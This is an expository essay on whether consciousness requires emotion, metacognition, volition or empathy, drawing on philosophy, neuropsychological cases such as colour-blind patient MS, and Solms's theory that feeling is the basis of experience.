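# Which human capacities consciousness needs: emotion, metacognition, volition and empathy

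## Consciousness, the four capacities and the senses of "necessary"

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about which mental capacities a being needs in order to have any experience at all. Four candidates are emotion, metacognition (monitoring or judging one's own mental states), volition (starting and steering one's own thought or action) and empathy (sharing another's feeling or being moved by it). The four occur together so reliably in healthy adults that it is hard to tell which ones experience depends on and which merely accompany it.

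A cook burns her hand on a hot pan. She hates the pain (emotion) and notices how much she minds it (metacognition). Her arm jerks back by reflex, but she decides to cross the kitchen and hold her hand under cold water (volition). A friend who is watching winces (empathy). Would the cook still feel heat on her palm if the burn did not bother her, if it bothered her but she never registered that it did, or if she could neither move nor want to move? Would the friend still see the pan without feeling any sympathy? Almost everyone will say yes about the friend. The answers about the cook are less obvious, and some theorists say no.

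### Phenomenal consciousness

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters for this question, when there is something it is like to be that being, and one of its mental states is conscious when there is something it is like to be in that state. The philosopher Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls this phenomenal consciousness or, equivalently, subjective experience. This definition is not very informative. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, defines the notion by example instead of analysing it. His list of experiences includes seeing a page, running a tune through your head, sudden fear after a near miss on the road, craving a dessert and dreaming. It excludes the growth of fingernails, your knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when you are not thinking about it, and the brain's response to a picture that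 appears for a few milliseconds before another covers it. Phenomenal consciousness is the obvious feature that everything in the first group has and everything in the second lacks.

Having experiences is different from being awake, although in everyday speech a "conscious" person is one who is neither asleep nor in a coma. Dreamers have experiences, and so do some patients under ketamine, an anaesthetic that at certain doses blocks signals from both the outside world and the body. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) describes such patients as unresponsive enough for invasive surgery but sometimes having vivid and terrifying experiences.

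A person can be conscious without being able to tell anyone. People with locked-in syndrome can usually do little more than blink and move their eyes up and down. Some lose even these movements, and Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that they stay conscious. In its most severe form, Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, can paralyse a patient so completely that the condition looks like brain death. Some patients who recovered from it remember being vividly conscious at the time.

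These patients lack only the movements needed to make a report. Researchers have not settled the stronger claim that some experience never becomes available for report even inside the mind. In their encyclopedia article *Consciousness*, Sergent and de Vignemont (2026) trace the dispute to an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. His participants briefly saw three rows of four letters and could afterwards name about four of the twelve. But if a tone indicated which row to report after the letters had gone, they could report that row, whichever it was. Ned Block took this as evidence that people experience more than they can report. He separated phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is a state's availability for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Others, including Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett, treat reportability as part of what makes a process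 conscious. The tone may also have changed what people experienced, not just what they remembered, so the experiment alone cannot settle the dispute.

Some theorists believe that experience requires some form of self-awareness. Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves this open, because defining consciousness to include awareness of oneself as conscious would settle the dispute in their favor before anyone had looked at the evidence. He also gives the example of someone who touches a snail's eyestalk and wonders whether the snail feels anything. This is a sensible question, but it wouldn't be if "conscious" simply meant "sensitive to touch" or "able to introspect".

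Chalmers lists four kinds of experience: sensory, affective, cognitive and agentive. The heat on the cook's palm is sensory, its awfulness is affective, her thought that she should have used a cloth is cognitive, and what it is like for her to reach for the tap is agentive. This list does not match the four capacities neatly, since it has no entry for metacognition or empathy. A capacity can also be at work without the matching experience, as when someone steers round a puddle while thinking about something else. Chalmers also warns about the word "sentience", which some writers use for any kind of experience and others only for experience that feels good or bad. Whether experience can occur without good or bad feeling is one of the main points in dispute, so a writer who switches between the two meanings has assumed an answer.

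### Demanding and undemanding forms

Each capacity has an elaborate form that adult humans show and a much simpler one that an infant or an animal might have.

The demanding form of the capacity for emotion is a named emotion, such as fear. The undemanding form is bare valence, the goodness or badness of a felt state, and a newborn with no idea of danger may still feel very bad. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, imagines Alice, who meets a bear in the woods. Her fear is about the bear and what it may do to her, so it takes some thought. Its central part is what Russell calls core affect, a raw feeling that blends how pleasant or unpleasant one feels with how energised. Core affect need not be about anything and needs no name. Russell compares it with feeling warm, which people could do before they had any concept of temperature. On a related view,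 set out in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, people get from the raw feeling to fear or sadness by applying emotion concepts that they have learned. Psychologists still argue about whether fear and anger are distinct kinds or regions in a space of feeling, though according to *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, pleasantness and arousal are perhaps the two dimensions on which they agree most.

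The demanding form of metacognition is reflective self-knowledge, which lets the cook think "I mind this more than I expected to". Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, call it declarative and contrast it with procedural metacognition, which needs no concepts and consists of signals such as a feeling of uncertainty. *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* makes much the same distinction, holding that a child can predict how well she will do at a task without having any belief about the state of her own memory.

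*Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016) tested for a simple form of metacognition in children too young to describe their minds. In one experiment, 29 infants aged 18 months watched an adult hide a toy in one of two boxes, waited between 3 and 12 seconds, and pointed to the box where they thought it was. They were then given that box to search, with the toy tucked into a pocket they could not reach. Infants who had pointed correctly searched for longer before giving up, although nothing in the box told them whether they had been right. Goupil and Kouider found no overall decrease in search time as the wait grew longer, which would be expected if a strong memory, without self-monitoring, explained both correct pointing and longer searching. With only 29 infants, however, failing to find an effect is not very strong evidence.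 They also recorded brain activity in 12-month-olds who were looking for briefly flashed faces. The infants showed a larger dip in the electrical signal after a wrong look, resembling the one adults produce when they make an error, but only for faces that stayed on the screen long enough for the infants to find them above chance.

Such a signal may not amount to awareness of one's own mental state. Subias and colleagues report that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all tend to peer into a set of tubes before choosing one if they have not seen where the food went, and peer less if they have. The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests that an animal in this position may just feel anxious or curious and act on the feeling, without knowing that it is ignorant. The psychologist Josef Perner says it is difficult to distinguish being in a state from knowing that one is in it.

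In its demanding form, volition means deliberate choice, in which someone judges an aim worth pursuing and acts on that judgement. Chalmers's example is a person who works to advance science because she thinks it important. In its undemanding form, a being simply has a goal and moves towards it, like the infants rummaging in their boxes. The philosopher Warren Quinn invented an even more minimal case, Radioman, who has a brute disposition to turn on radios and no purpose in doing so. Declan Smithies, following Quinn, denies that Radioman really desires to turn them on; Chalmers is inclined to say that he does. Pursuing a goal may not always bring feeling with it. Chalmers cites neuroscientists who distinguish motivation ("wanting") from pleasure ("liking") and argue that each can occur without the other. Volition also has parts (the drive to act, the selection of an act, control of the body,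 and the sense of being the one who acts), and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

Russell defines empathy as a feeling, directed at something, that comes from mentally simulating another's experience, and he notes that the everyday word probably also implies a kindly response. That fuller sense, compassion, is the most demanding form, and merely detecting another's state is the least. A swindler who can tell when his victim gets nervous detects the nervousness without sharing it. Strictly speaking, he is mindreading, which means working out what another being believes, wants or feels, and not empathising. An animal that bolts when its neighbour bolts may be doing even less. Detection is still relevant here because someone who thinks that consciousness grew out of social life could have either detection or compassion in mind.

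The two forms matter because a counterexample to a claim about one may not refute the same claim about the other. Whoever chooses deliberately also pursues goals, and whoever is afraid of a bear also feels bad. A being without the simple form therefore lacks the elaborate one too, but a being without the elaborate form may still have the simple one. For example, one-year-olds look like a clear counterexample to the claim that only beings who can reflect on their own minds have experiences, since children begin to report accurately on what they know at about three or four and hardly anyone thinks that experience starts so late. They are not a counterexample to the weaker claim that experience requires an automatic confidence signal, because they apparently have that signal. The weaker claim may still be false for other reasons.

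Even that refutation relies on the conviction that infants are conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* raises the question of how much such judgments about particular creatures should count against a well-argued theory. They are presumably not decisive, but a theorist who denies that one-year-olds have experiences needs very good arguments.

### Three senses of "necessary"

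If neurologists found that everyone who lost a certain capacity also lost consciousness, they would have learned that consciousness in the human brain needs either that capacity or some piece of tissue on which both depend. Bayne and colleagues point out an ambiguity even here. Neuroscientists often describe the systems beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as enabling consciousness. These systems may enable it as lightning enables a forest fire, which a burning cigarette could also have started. In that case, electrical stimulation of the cortex could in principle replace them. Or they may be part of what consciousness physically consists in, so that no outside stimulus could replace them. In CIFAR's *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (2020), Anil Seth makes the same distinction about the body, separating the claim that it shapes experience from the so-called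 externalists' claim that there could be no experience without it.

A much stronger claim is that every possible conscious being needs the capacity, whatever that being is made of and however it came about. Human consciousness could need a capacity only because of how human minds are built, and other conscious beings might not need it. One person who has experiences but lacks the capacity would refute the universal claim, since people are among the possible conscious beings. But no number of patients who lose the capacity and consciousness together can establish it. Establishing it requires an argument about what experience is. The usual reply to such an argument is a thought experiment about a being who has experience without the capacity, and the dispute then moves to whether that being is really possible.

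A capacity might also be necessary in a historical sense, if a being needs it to become conscious but not to stay conscious. Bayne and colleagues illustrate this with a brain that surgeons have removed from its skull and kept alive, and with a cerebral organoid, a small structure resembling developing brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. If the removed brain had experiences, consciousness would not require ongoing contact with the world, but it might still require past contact. Only a conscious organoid would be evidence against a need for past contact, because it has never had any.

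The same goes for people. If a man loses his emotions to a brain injury at fifty but still sees and hears, a defender of emotion can say that his earlier feelings had already enabled his consciousness to develop. Testing the developmental claim would require someone who had lacked the capacity from the start, and Chalmers knows of no human being who lacks affect as a whole. All three readings of "necessary" leave open whether all experience depends on the capacity or only one kind does, as sight depends on the visual system but hearing does not.

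### Three families of theory

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the late 1980s, a content is conscious when it is available across the brain to many processes at once, such as attention, decision-making and the control of action. Higher-order theorists hold that a mental state is conscious only if its owner is suitably aware of being in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains that for some of them this awareness resembles perception and for others it is a thought. First-order theorists think that the right kind of perceptual or bodily state can be conscious without any such awareness. In Victor Lamme's first-order theory, a state is conscious when activity loops back and forth among the sensory areas of the brain.

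Lamme's view does not obviously require any of the four capacities. In global workspace theory, decision and action are among the processes that receive a conscious content, and a recent extension by Claire Sergent and others adds emotion and motivation, but it is not clear whether a being that lacked one of these receivers would therefore lack experience. Higher-order theory, by contrast, requires a form of metacognition for every conscious state. Sergent and de Vignemont mention the worry that this requirement is too demanding for young infants and for animals with simpler nervous systems. How serious the worry is depends on whether the required awareness has to be reflective or can be something closer to the infants' confidence signal.

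## Telling conditions for having experience from conditions on its content

Higher-order theorists say that experience requires a form of metacognition. The natural way to test a claim like this is to look for people who have lost the capacity and see whether they still experience anything. But some brain injuries remove only one kind of experience, while a few remove all of it, as far as anyone can tell.

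### Losing colour and losing everything

MS was a 22-year-old police cadet when a viral inflammation damaged both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not see colours, although signals about colour still reached his brain. Zihl and Heywood, in *The contribution of single case studies to the neuroscience of vision*, describe a test in which he had to arrange coloured chips of equal brightness in order of hue. His error score was 1245, about what random placement would give and the worst on record. The average over 46 published cases of colour blindness from brain damage is 582. Shown two reds and a green of the same brightness, MS cannot pick out the green. Yet he can see a red patch on a green background, because he sees the border between the two colours even though they look the same to him. He can also tell which way a striped pattern is moving when its stripes differ only in colour.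 He apparently sees these things rather than guessing, since *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour* reports that a patient with this condition sees such a figure effortlessly and quite consciously.

Zihl and Heywood (2015), in *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision*, describe another patient, LM, who lost the ability to see movement after a haemorrhage on both sides of her brain. She told Zihl that people and cars were suddenly here and then there, and disappeared in between. Liquids looked frozen, like a glacier, which made it very hard to pour tea. They report that her colour vision, her recognition of faces and objects and her judgement of distance were normal. She eventually learned to pour by watching the gap between the tea and the rim of the cup, and stopping when it was about a centimetre.

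Damage to the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, can cause coma, in which a person seems to lose all experience rather than just colour or movement. The neuropsychologist Solms (2019) reports in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* that the smallest brainstem injuries that cause coma lie in or near the parabrachial nuclei, clusters of cells in the part of the brainstem called the pons.

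Colour vision is therefore a content condition, because people without it lack one kind of experience but still have others. What the brainstem injury destroys seems to be an existence condition, something that humans, at least, need in order to have any experience at all.

The conclusion drawn from MS is more secure than the one drawn from coma. MS still sees borders and hears questions, and one such experience is enough to show that a person can be conscious without seeing colours. In coma, researchers have to infer that no experience remains, and the patients who were conscious throughout severe Guillain–Barré syndrome show that such inferences can be wrong. Restoring responsiveness provides somewhat better evidence. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (Newen and Montemayor, 2025) describes an experiment in which electrical stimulation of part of the thalamus,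 a structure deep in the brain, woke macaques from anaesthesia. The animals went under again as soon as the stimulation stopped. While awake, they reacted to pain and to things around them, but they could not do tasks that require focused attention. The experiment still measures responsiveness rather than experience, but because the effect is reversible, permanent damage elsewhere cannot explain it.

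Coma also seems to end emotion, metacognition, volition and empathy all at once. So although it is good evidence that human experience depends on a certain part of the brain, it is no evidence about which of the four capacities, if any, experience depends on.

### Level and contents

Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction between the level of consciousness and its contents. Solms traces it to Moruzzi and Magoun, who found in cats that damage to the core of the brainstem abolishes consciousness. The theory at the time was that consciousness arose in the cortex from sensory input, so cutting off that input should have put the animals to sleep, but it did not. Moruzzi and Magoun still treated the cortex as the source of contents, such as colours and sounds, but held that the brainstem sets the level, meaning how awake or aroused the animal is. Solms thinks this only saved a failed theory,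 because he believes wakefulness has a felt quality of its own.

Experiments divide along the same line, into those on the contents of consciousness and those on its level. Bayne (2007), in *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures*, illustrates research on contents with binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture, such as a sunflower and a house, and the viewer sees only one of them at a time. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to press levers to indicate which picture they saw, and found that activity in the inferior temporal cortex matched these reports best. The monkeys were awake throughout, and only what they saw changed. Researchers who study level compare conscious subjects with unconscious ones, for example before and after an anaesthetic, and their results point to the thalamus and the structures beneath it. Morales and Lau (2018), in *The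 Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, point out that neuroscientists use "state consciousness" for being conscious overall, while philosophers use it for the consciousness of a single mental state.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch holds that the deep brainstem nuclei enable consciousness but do not provide its content. In a definition that Morales and Lau quote, he describes the neural correlate of an experience as the smallest set of neural events that suffices for it, given the appropriate enabling conditions. For example, activity in the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex, accompanies seeing a face in someone who is already conscious. But if an experimenter kept that patch in a bottle and stimulated it there, Bayne observes, there would presumably be no experience of a face or of anything else.

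The word "enabler" leaves open whether the brainstem only triggers consciousness, as lightning starts a forest fire, or is itself part of consciousness. Bayne argues that it is part of consciousness, but he admits that talk of correlates makes the two possibilities hard to distinguish. The brainstem would be active during every experience on either account.

The claim that consciousness needs a certain capacity has the same ambiguity. A person with no drive to breathe would soon lose consciousness for good, but it doesn't follow that the drive to breathe is part of seeing a house. So even if experience always stopped when volition or feeling did, that alone would not make volition or feeling part of experience.

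Another problem with "level" is that it suggests a single scale. Clinicians often put coma at the bottom, ordinary wakefulness at the top, and anaesthesia, deep sleep, dreaming and drowsiness in between. Bayne objects that this makes a person more conscious when awake than when dreaming, which he sees no reason to believe. A nightmare can be far more vivid than waiting in a queue. The two conditions differ in what the person can do with the contents of experience, since a waking person can reason about them and store them in memory in ways that a dreamer cannot. Bayne later developed the criticism with Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen, and they proposed replacing the single scale with several dimensions.

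If they are right, a capacity is not necessary for having experience just because its loss lowers a patient's score. Someone who can no longer plan or concentrate will look less alert to a neurologist but may be experiencing just as much as before. A capacity is necessary only if losing it ends experience altogether, and even the lowest score does not guarantee that this has happened, because a conscious patient who cannot move would also score very low.

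### One field or many blocks

Whether there are general conditions for having experience, beyond a working brain, depends partly on how the contents of experience fit together. Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, contrasts two views. On the building-block view, a person's consciousness at any moment consists of separate experiences, such as the sight of red, the taste of coffee and the feel of wind from the window. Discovering what makes one of them conscious would then show what makes all of them conscious. The neuroscientists Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels explicitly hold a version of this view, in which activity at each stage of visual processing has its own small consciousness and the brain then brings these together.

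Searle prefers the unified-field view, on which only someone who is already conscious can see red, and seeing it changes the shape of the existing conscious field. He imagines waking from dreamless sleep in a completely dark room. You feel little besides the bed and the covers, but your brain must differ from how it was a moment earlier, when you felt nothing. He thinks neuroscientists should look for that difference.

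Searle also describes a test in which experimenters take a totally unconscious patient whose brain otherwise works and trigger whatever brain activity normally goes with seeing red. If the building-block view is right, the patient should experience red and nothing else. Searle doubts this would happen, but he presents the disagreement as one for experiments to settle.

Bayne favours the field view because consciousness usually comes and goes as a whole. Someone who wakes up does not regain sight first, then hearing, then feeling. He also knows of no patient with an experience that belongs to no overall perspective, which one might expect if the brain had to combine separate experiences and sometimes failed. But he gives his opponents a decent reply to the point about waking. When a power station fails, every appliance in the house goes off, but that does not make the appliances one machine.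 Both views can therefore explain why a small brainstem injury ends all experience, so coma is not much help in choosing between them. Research on the contents of consciousness may not help much either. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne argue in *Explanation in the science of consciousness* that the search for neural correlates presupposes a particular model of consciousness, which they name after Lite-Brite, a toy in which children make pictures by plugging coloured pegs into a lit board.

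On the building-block view, there may be no particular kind of content that every conscious being must have. A person could lack experiences of colour, sound or pain and still be conscious, provided some other experience remained. Bayne's version of the field view has a similar consequence. He says that if the field were active but no content entered it, there would be nothing it is like to be that person.

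Studying the loss of one capacity at a time cannot show whether experience requires at least one of several capacities. One patient might have experience without emotion, a second without metacognition, a third without volition and a fourth without empathy. Together these patients would show that none of the four is an existence condition by itself, but not that a being could lack all four and still experience something. Perhaps experience requires either emotion or volition, in which case a patient who lacked only one of them could still have experience.

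Stronger claims can still be refuted despite this limit. One such claim is that feeling belongs to the field itself, and so to every experience whatever its content. A single patient who saw a house without any feeling at all would refute it, even if that patient still had the other three capacities.

### Single states, whole beings and their histories

A requirement can apply to each mental state or to the being who has it. "Every conscious state feels good or bad to some degree" is a per-state condition. "Every conscious being has some states that feel good or bad" is a whole-being condition. The per-state condition implies the whole-being condition, which is much weaker. A glance at a grey wall that leaves you completely indifferent counts against only the per-state condition. A conscious being who never felt good or bad about anything would refute both.

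Most defenders of higher-order theory apply it to each mental state separately, so that a state is conscious only if the person is aware of it. A single experience that a person was in no way aware of would therefore refute the theory, even if she could still monitor her other experiences. Such an experience would be hard to discover, because she could not tell anyone about it.

MS had seen colours for 22 years before his illness, so his case bears on what it takes to keep consciousness, not to acquire it. People who have lacked a capacity from birth would be a better test of what it takes to acquire consciousness, but their brains may have developed differently to compensate. *Visual Neuropsychology in Development* cites evidence that children can stay sensitive to motion after damage to the primary visual cortex if they were born with the damage, but not if it came later. So a child born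 with damage to the area that normally supports a capacity may never have lacked that capacity.

Some children are born with little or no cerebral cortex. Solms and Bayne both treat them as evidence that consciousness does not require a cortex, because the children respond to their surroundings and express pleasure and distress. If these children do have experiences, they both acquired and kept consciousness without a normal cortex. Newen and Montemayor accept that the children probably feel comfort and distress, but deny that more complex consciousness is possible without a cortex. The children cannot describe what they feel, so both sides rely on interpreting their behaviour.

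### How a dissociation can mislead

A dissociation is a case in which a person loses one capacity and keeps another. Fink (2011), in *Independence and Connections of Pain and Suffering*, uses chocolate to explain why such cases are useful. All the chocolate he had ever eaten was sweet, until he tried a bar that was 99 per cent pure. He learned from it that chocolate can taste of chocolate without being sweet, which he could not have learned from any number of sweet bars. Unusual patients can likewise show that one capacity does not require another that normally accompanies it, but they are harder to interpret.

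Bouvier and Engel's *Behavioral deficits and cortical damage loci in cerebral achromatopsia* (2006) reports that colour loss from brain damage is often incomplete, which makes MS, who ordered the chips at random, an especially valuable case. LM's loss was less complete than her story suggests. Her predictions of a moving target's position failed above about 6 degrees of visual angle per second, and Zeki's *Area V5* reports that she had a range of motion-related abilities at speeds below 10. She is good evidence that experience continues without the sight of fast movement, but weaker evidence that it continues without any sight of movement.

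Other tissue may also have taken over. Morales and Lau note that brains rewire after injury and often have backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms can produce an experience, destroying one leaves the experience in place, even if the destroyed one had been producing it. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that a piece of tissue is necessary. Claims about capacities are simpler to check in principle, because researchers can test for the capacity itself instead of relying on a scan. A patient who still gets frightened has not lost emotion, even if the supposed emotion centre is gone.

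Incomplete loss and takeover both make a capacity look more dispensable than it is, but confusing having an experience with reporting it can make a capacity look necessary when it is not. Patients with extinction notice an object on their left when it is alone, but ignore it when another appears on their right. Bayne describes studies by Geraint Rees and colleagues in which whether patients noticed the object correlated with activity in frontal and parietal systems for attention and working memory. That activity may be what makes the patient conscious of the object. Or, as Ned Block has suggested, the patient may experience the ignored object but be unable to report it. Bayne assumes that the patient does not experience it, but regards Block's suggestion as a serious possibility.

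The problem is worst for metacognition and volition, because saying "I see it" requires both a judgement about one's own mind and a voluntary act. A patient who completely lost either capacity would stop saying such things, whether or not the experiences had stopped. Emotion and empathy are easier to study in this respect, since a patient could presumably lose either and still answer questions about what they see.

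Even patients who talk freely may be poor guides to what they have lost. Many people who lose colour vision complain that everything looks grey, but MS does not. He seems mystified when asked to describe the colour of a single surface, and he never spontaneously calls anything black, white or grey, though he will say which of two surfaces is brighter. Zihl and Heywood suggest that people can comment on missing colour only while they have some colour vision left. They mention a stroke patient who at first was unaware that anything was wrong and complained more as his colour vision returned.

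Finally, a single brain injury usually removes several capacities. The neuroanatomist Alfred Walter Campbell remarked in 1905 that natural damage is hardly ever confined to the piece of cortex one is interested in. MS also has trouble recognising objects and is blind in most of the left half of his visual field, and LM's damage extended well beyond the motion area. When a patient loses consciousness along with several capacities, nobody can say which loss was responsible. But the extra losses don't weaken the conclusion that consciousness can do without a particular capacity if the patient remains conscious despite all of them.

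### The test

Anyone who claims that experience requires a certain capacity, and anyone who cites a patient against the claim, should be able to answer these questions:

1. Which form of the capacity does the claim concern? Must each conscious state have it or only the being as a whole, and does the being need it to become conscious or to stay conscious?
2. Has the person lost that capacity completely, whatever the scan looks like?
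3. Does any experience remain, and how could anyone tell if the person were unable to report it?
4. If some experience remains, what kind is missing?
5. If none seems to remain, what else did the injury take away?
6. Which capacities did the person keep that might be sustaining experience instead?

One possible whole-being condition on staying conscious is that people must be able to see colours to go on having any experience. MS is a fair test of this because his loss of colour vision is about as complete as such losses get. His brain still uses differences in wavelength to find borders and movement, but that is not the same as seeing red. He clearly has experiences, since he sees the patch on its background and can say which of two surfaces is brighter. He can also report them, because he can speak and understands the questions, even if some puzzle him. His experience lacks colour, possibly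 including grey.

Colour vision is therefore a content condition. MS's case cannot show whether people need it to become conscious in the first place, but people who have been totally blind from birth show that they don't, since they have never seen a colour and are obviously conscious. MS kept the rest of his sight, along with hearing and touch, and these might be sustaining his experience, so his case is no reason to think that a person could lose every sense and still experience something.

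## The argument that feeling is the basis of all experience

When a brainstem injury ends all experience, some neuroscientists think the critical loss is feeling. Jaak Panksepp, who spent nearly five decades mapping the emotional systems of the mammalian brain, considered feeling the most basic form of consciousness, as do the neurologist Antonio Damasio and Solms. Solms goes furthest, because he thinks that seeing, hearing and thinking are conscious only if feeling is there first.

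Panksepp, Damasio and Solms describe feeling in slightly different ways. Panksepp's *Affective consciousness* (2005) suggests that core emotional feelings reflect the activity of brain systems that produce instinctive behaviour. He names seven, in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, FEAR, RAGE, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. Damasio began with the body, and proposed that pleasant feelings register that the chances of survival and reproduction are improving, and unpleasant feelings that they are worsening. According to Solms, Damasio later accepted Panksepp's evidence that feelings arise in the brainstem and the emotional circuits connected with it, not in the cortex. Solms adds a theory of what feelings do for an animal that has them.

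In Solms's version, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Perception and memory can do their work without any experience.
2. A feeling cannot occur without experience, because a feeling that nobody feels is not a feeling.
3. The upper brainstem generates feeling.
4. Very small injuries to the upper brainstem abolish consciousness.
5. The loss of large parts of the cortex, or even nearly all of it, does not.
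6. So feeling is the basic form of consciousness, and all other experience depends on it.

Two parts of the upper brainstem are most important to this argument. The reticular activating system is a set of cell groups that keep the rest of the brain aroused, partly by releasing chemicals such as serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine. The periaqueductal grey is a column of tissue around a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain, and Solms believes signals about all of an animal's needs converge there.

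Solms says that consciousness itself is affective, and that when no need is pressing we still have a default feeling, Panksepp's SEEKING, which amounts at least to an interest in the world. Affect would then be necessary for consciousness to exist at all, and apparently for every conscious state, so that even a calm look at a grey wall would have some feeling behind it.

### From a bodily need to a feeling

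In *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, Solms (2021) explains the theory with the example of a room full of carbon dioxide. Normally you feel nothing, because breathing automatically keeps the balance of oxygen and carbon dioxide in your blood within a safe range. In this room the balance leaves that range, and ordinary breathing can't restore it. Solms calls this departure from the safe range a need, which is not yet a feeling.

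You probably have other needs at the same moment, such as being very tired while you are frightened. Solms points out that the brain can't simply add these up. If your fear of a fire stands at 5 out of 10 and your sleepiness at 9, you can't work out what to do from a total of 14 out of 20, and it would be dangerous to sleep just because sleepiness scores higher. The brain has to treat needs as different in kind, which he thinks is partly why thirst feels different from fear. It also has to choose between them, because you can't flee and sleep at once. He thinks this choice happens mainly in the periaqueductal grey, where the brain ranks needs in light of the opportunities around you. You don't feel the needs that aren't chosen, and the body deals with them automatically, so someone running from danger may wet himself without thinking about it.

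Suppose the need for air takes priority. You have never been in this building, so you can't predict which way leads out, and you try one. If the air gets worse, you feel more suffocated and turn round, but if it improves, the feeling eases and you keep going. On Solms's account, you feel growing uncertainty about meeting the need as unpleasure and shrinking uncertainty as pleasure. Once you have learned a reliable response to a situation, the response becomes automatic and the feeling fades.

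"Uncertainty" is a slightly odd word for this, since a man who is certain that he is about to suffocate still feels distress. Solms can reply that some of the body's expectations are fixed. The man's body expects breathable air even when he knows he won't get it, and his sensations keep contradicting that expectation.

Solms developed the mathematics with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free-energy principle says that living things persist by keeping down the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. The central expression is:

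F = ½(e·ω·e − log ω), where e = Φ(M) − ψ(Q)

M stands for the organism's actions, and Φ(M) for the sensory signals it receives when it acts that way. Q is the organism's estimate of the state of the outside world or of its body, and ψ(Q) stands for the signals that its internal model predicts from that estimate. The prediction error, e, is the difference between Φ(M) and ψ(Q). Precision, ω, is how reliable the brain takes a signal to be, and "log" is the natural logarithm. F is free energy, which the organism has to keep low.

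With a single signal, an error of 2 and a precision of 1, free energy is ½ × (4 − 0) = 2. If you move towards the door and the error drops to 1, free energy drops to 0.5. You can also reduce the error by correcting your estimate of the world, or you can change the precision instead. In Solms's equations the precision, ω, changes at the rate ½(1/ω − e²), where e is the error, so it settles at ω = 1/e². For an error of 2 that is 0.25, so the brain gives the signal less weight, and free energy falls to about 1.19 although the error is still 2.

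Solms matches these three adjustments with action, perception and affect. This step introduces feeling, because he simply describes the adjustment of ω as "affect", though nothing in the algebra requires it. He agrees that thermostats feel nothing, that the body regulates blood pressure unconsciously, and that one can easily imagine an organism or machine whose precision settings are automatic. He also concedes that a system without consciousness could conceivably do everything he assigns to feeling. He replies that walking doesn't strictly require legs either, but we walk with them.

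That reply is fair if we already know that feeling does this job in us. The main evidence that it does is anatomical. The reticular activating system adjusts precision, which corresponds to how strongly neurons respond to error signals. Stimulating the same tissue changes people's moods, and destroying it causes coma. But this links feeling to a region that does several things, not to ω in particular. Solms's 2019 paper cites no experiment that measured precision and compared it with how good or bad people felt. Seth's review *Mixed feelings about a hard problem* (2021) adds that researchers usually associate the adjustment of precision with attention, which is not the same as consciousness. Solms gives special priority to signals from inside the body, but it is still unclear why adjusting their weight should feel like something if adjusting the weight of a sound need not.

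### Feelings that nobody feels

Solms uses the contrast between perception and feeling to argue that we should look for the basis of experience in feeling. He relies on a review by the psychologist John Kihlstrom for evidence that perception and learning can be unconscious. Solms's book makes the stronger claim that we are unaware of most of what we perceive and learn, and Seth denies that there is good evidence for this. Seth may be right, but Solms's argument only requires that perception is sometimes unconscious.

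Solms contrasts vision, which can happen unconsciously, with feeling, asking who ever heard of a feeling that you cannot feel. But a visual experience that nobody has makes no more sense than an unfelt feeling. Only visual processing, the brain's use of signals from the eyes, can happen unconsciously. The fair comparison is therefore with affective processing, in which the brain marks something as good or bad and adjusts behaviour accordingly. If that can also happen without experience, the contrast does not set feeling apart from vision.

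In experiments reported in 2005, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for participants to see them consciously, then let the participants pour and drink a fruit-flavoured beverage. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. In a second experiment, happy faces made thirsty people willing to pay more for the drink. Yet the participants' reports of how they felt did not change. Winkielman and Berridge concluded that the faces had caused an affective reaction, a form of liking or disliking, without any conscious feeling.

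Solms reserves the word "affect" for reactions that an organism feels, so he would count the participants' reaction as an unfelt evaluation, much like the many needs that the brain handles without our noticing. That is consistent, but it makes it true by definition that feelings are always felt. We could also reserve "seeing" for conscious seeing, but that wouldn't show where consciousness comes from. A better reply is that the participants did feel something, but too faintly or briefly for it to show up in their ratings. That might be true, but someone who doubts unconscious perception can say the same about faint visual experiences, so this reply defends the second premise but casts doubt on the first.

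Affective blindsight raises a similar problem. In *Affect before diagnosis*, White (2026) describes patients who have lost the primary visual cortex and cannot consciously see faces in the blind part of their visual field, but can distinguish emotional expressions there better than chance. The signals apparently reach the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions, by a route that bypasses the cortex. White, a psychiatrist who wants his profession to take Panksepp seriously, counts this as evidence for subcortical affect, and notes that bodily responses to the unseen expressions are faster and stronger when the cortex is suppressed.

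Whether this helps Solms depends on what the patients feel. A patient who becomes uneasy without knowing why has a conscious feeling about an unconscious perception, as Solms would predict. But if her skin and pupils react while she feels nothing, she has affective processing without experience. Correct guesses and bodily responses are compatible with either case.

### Animals and children without a cortex

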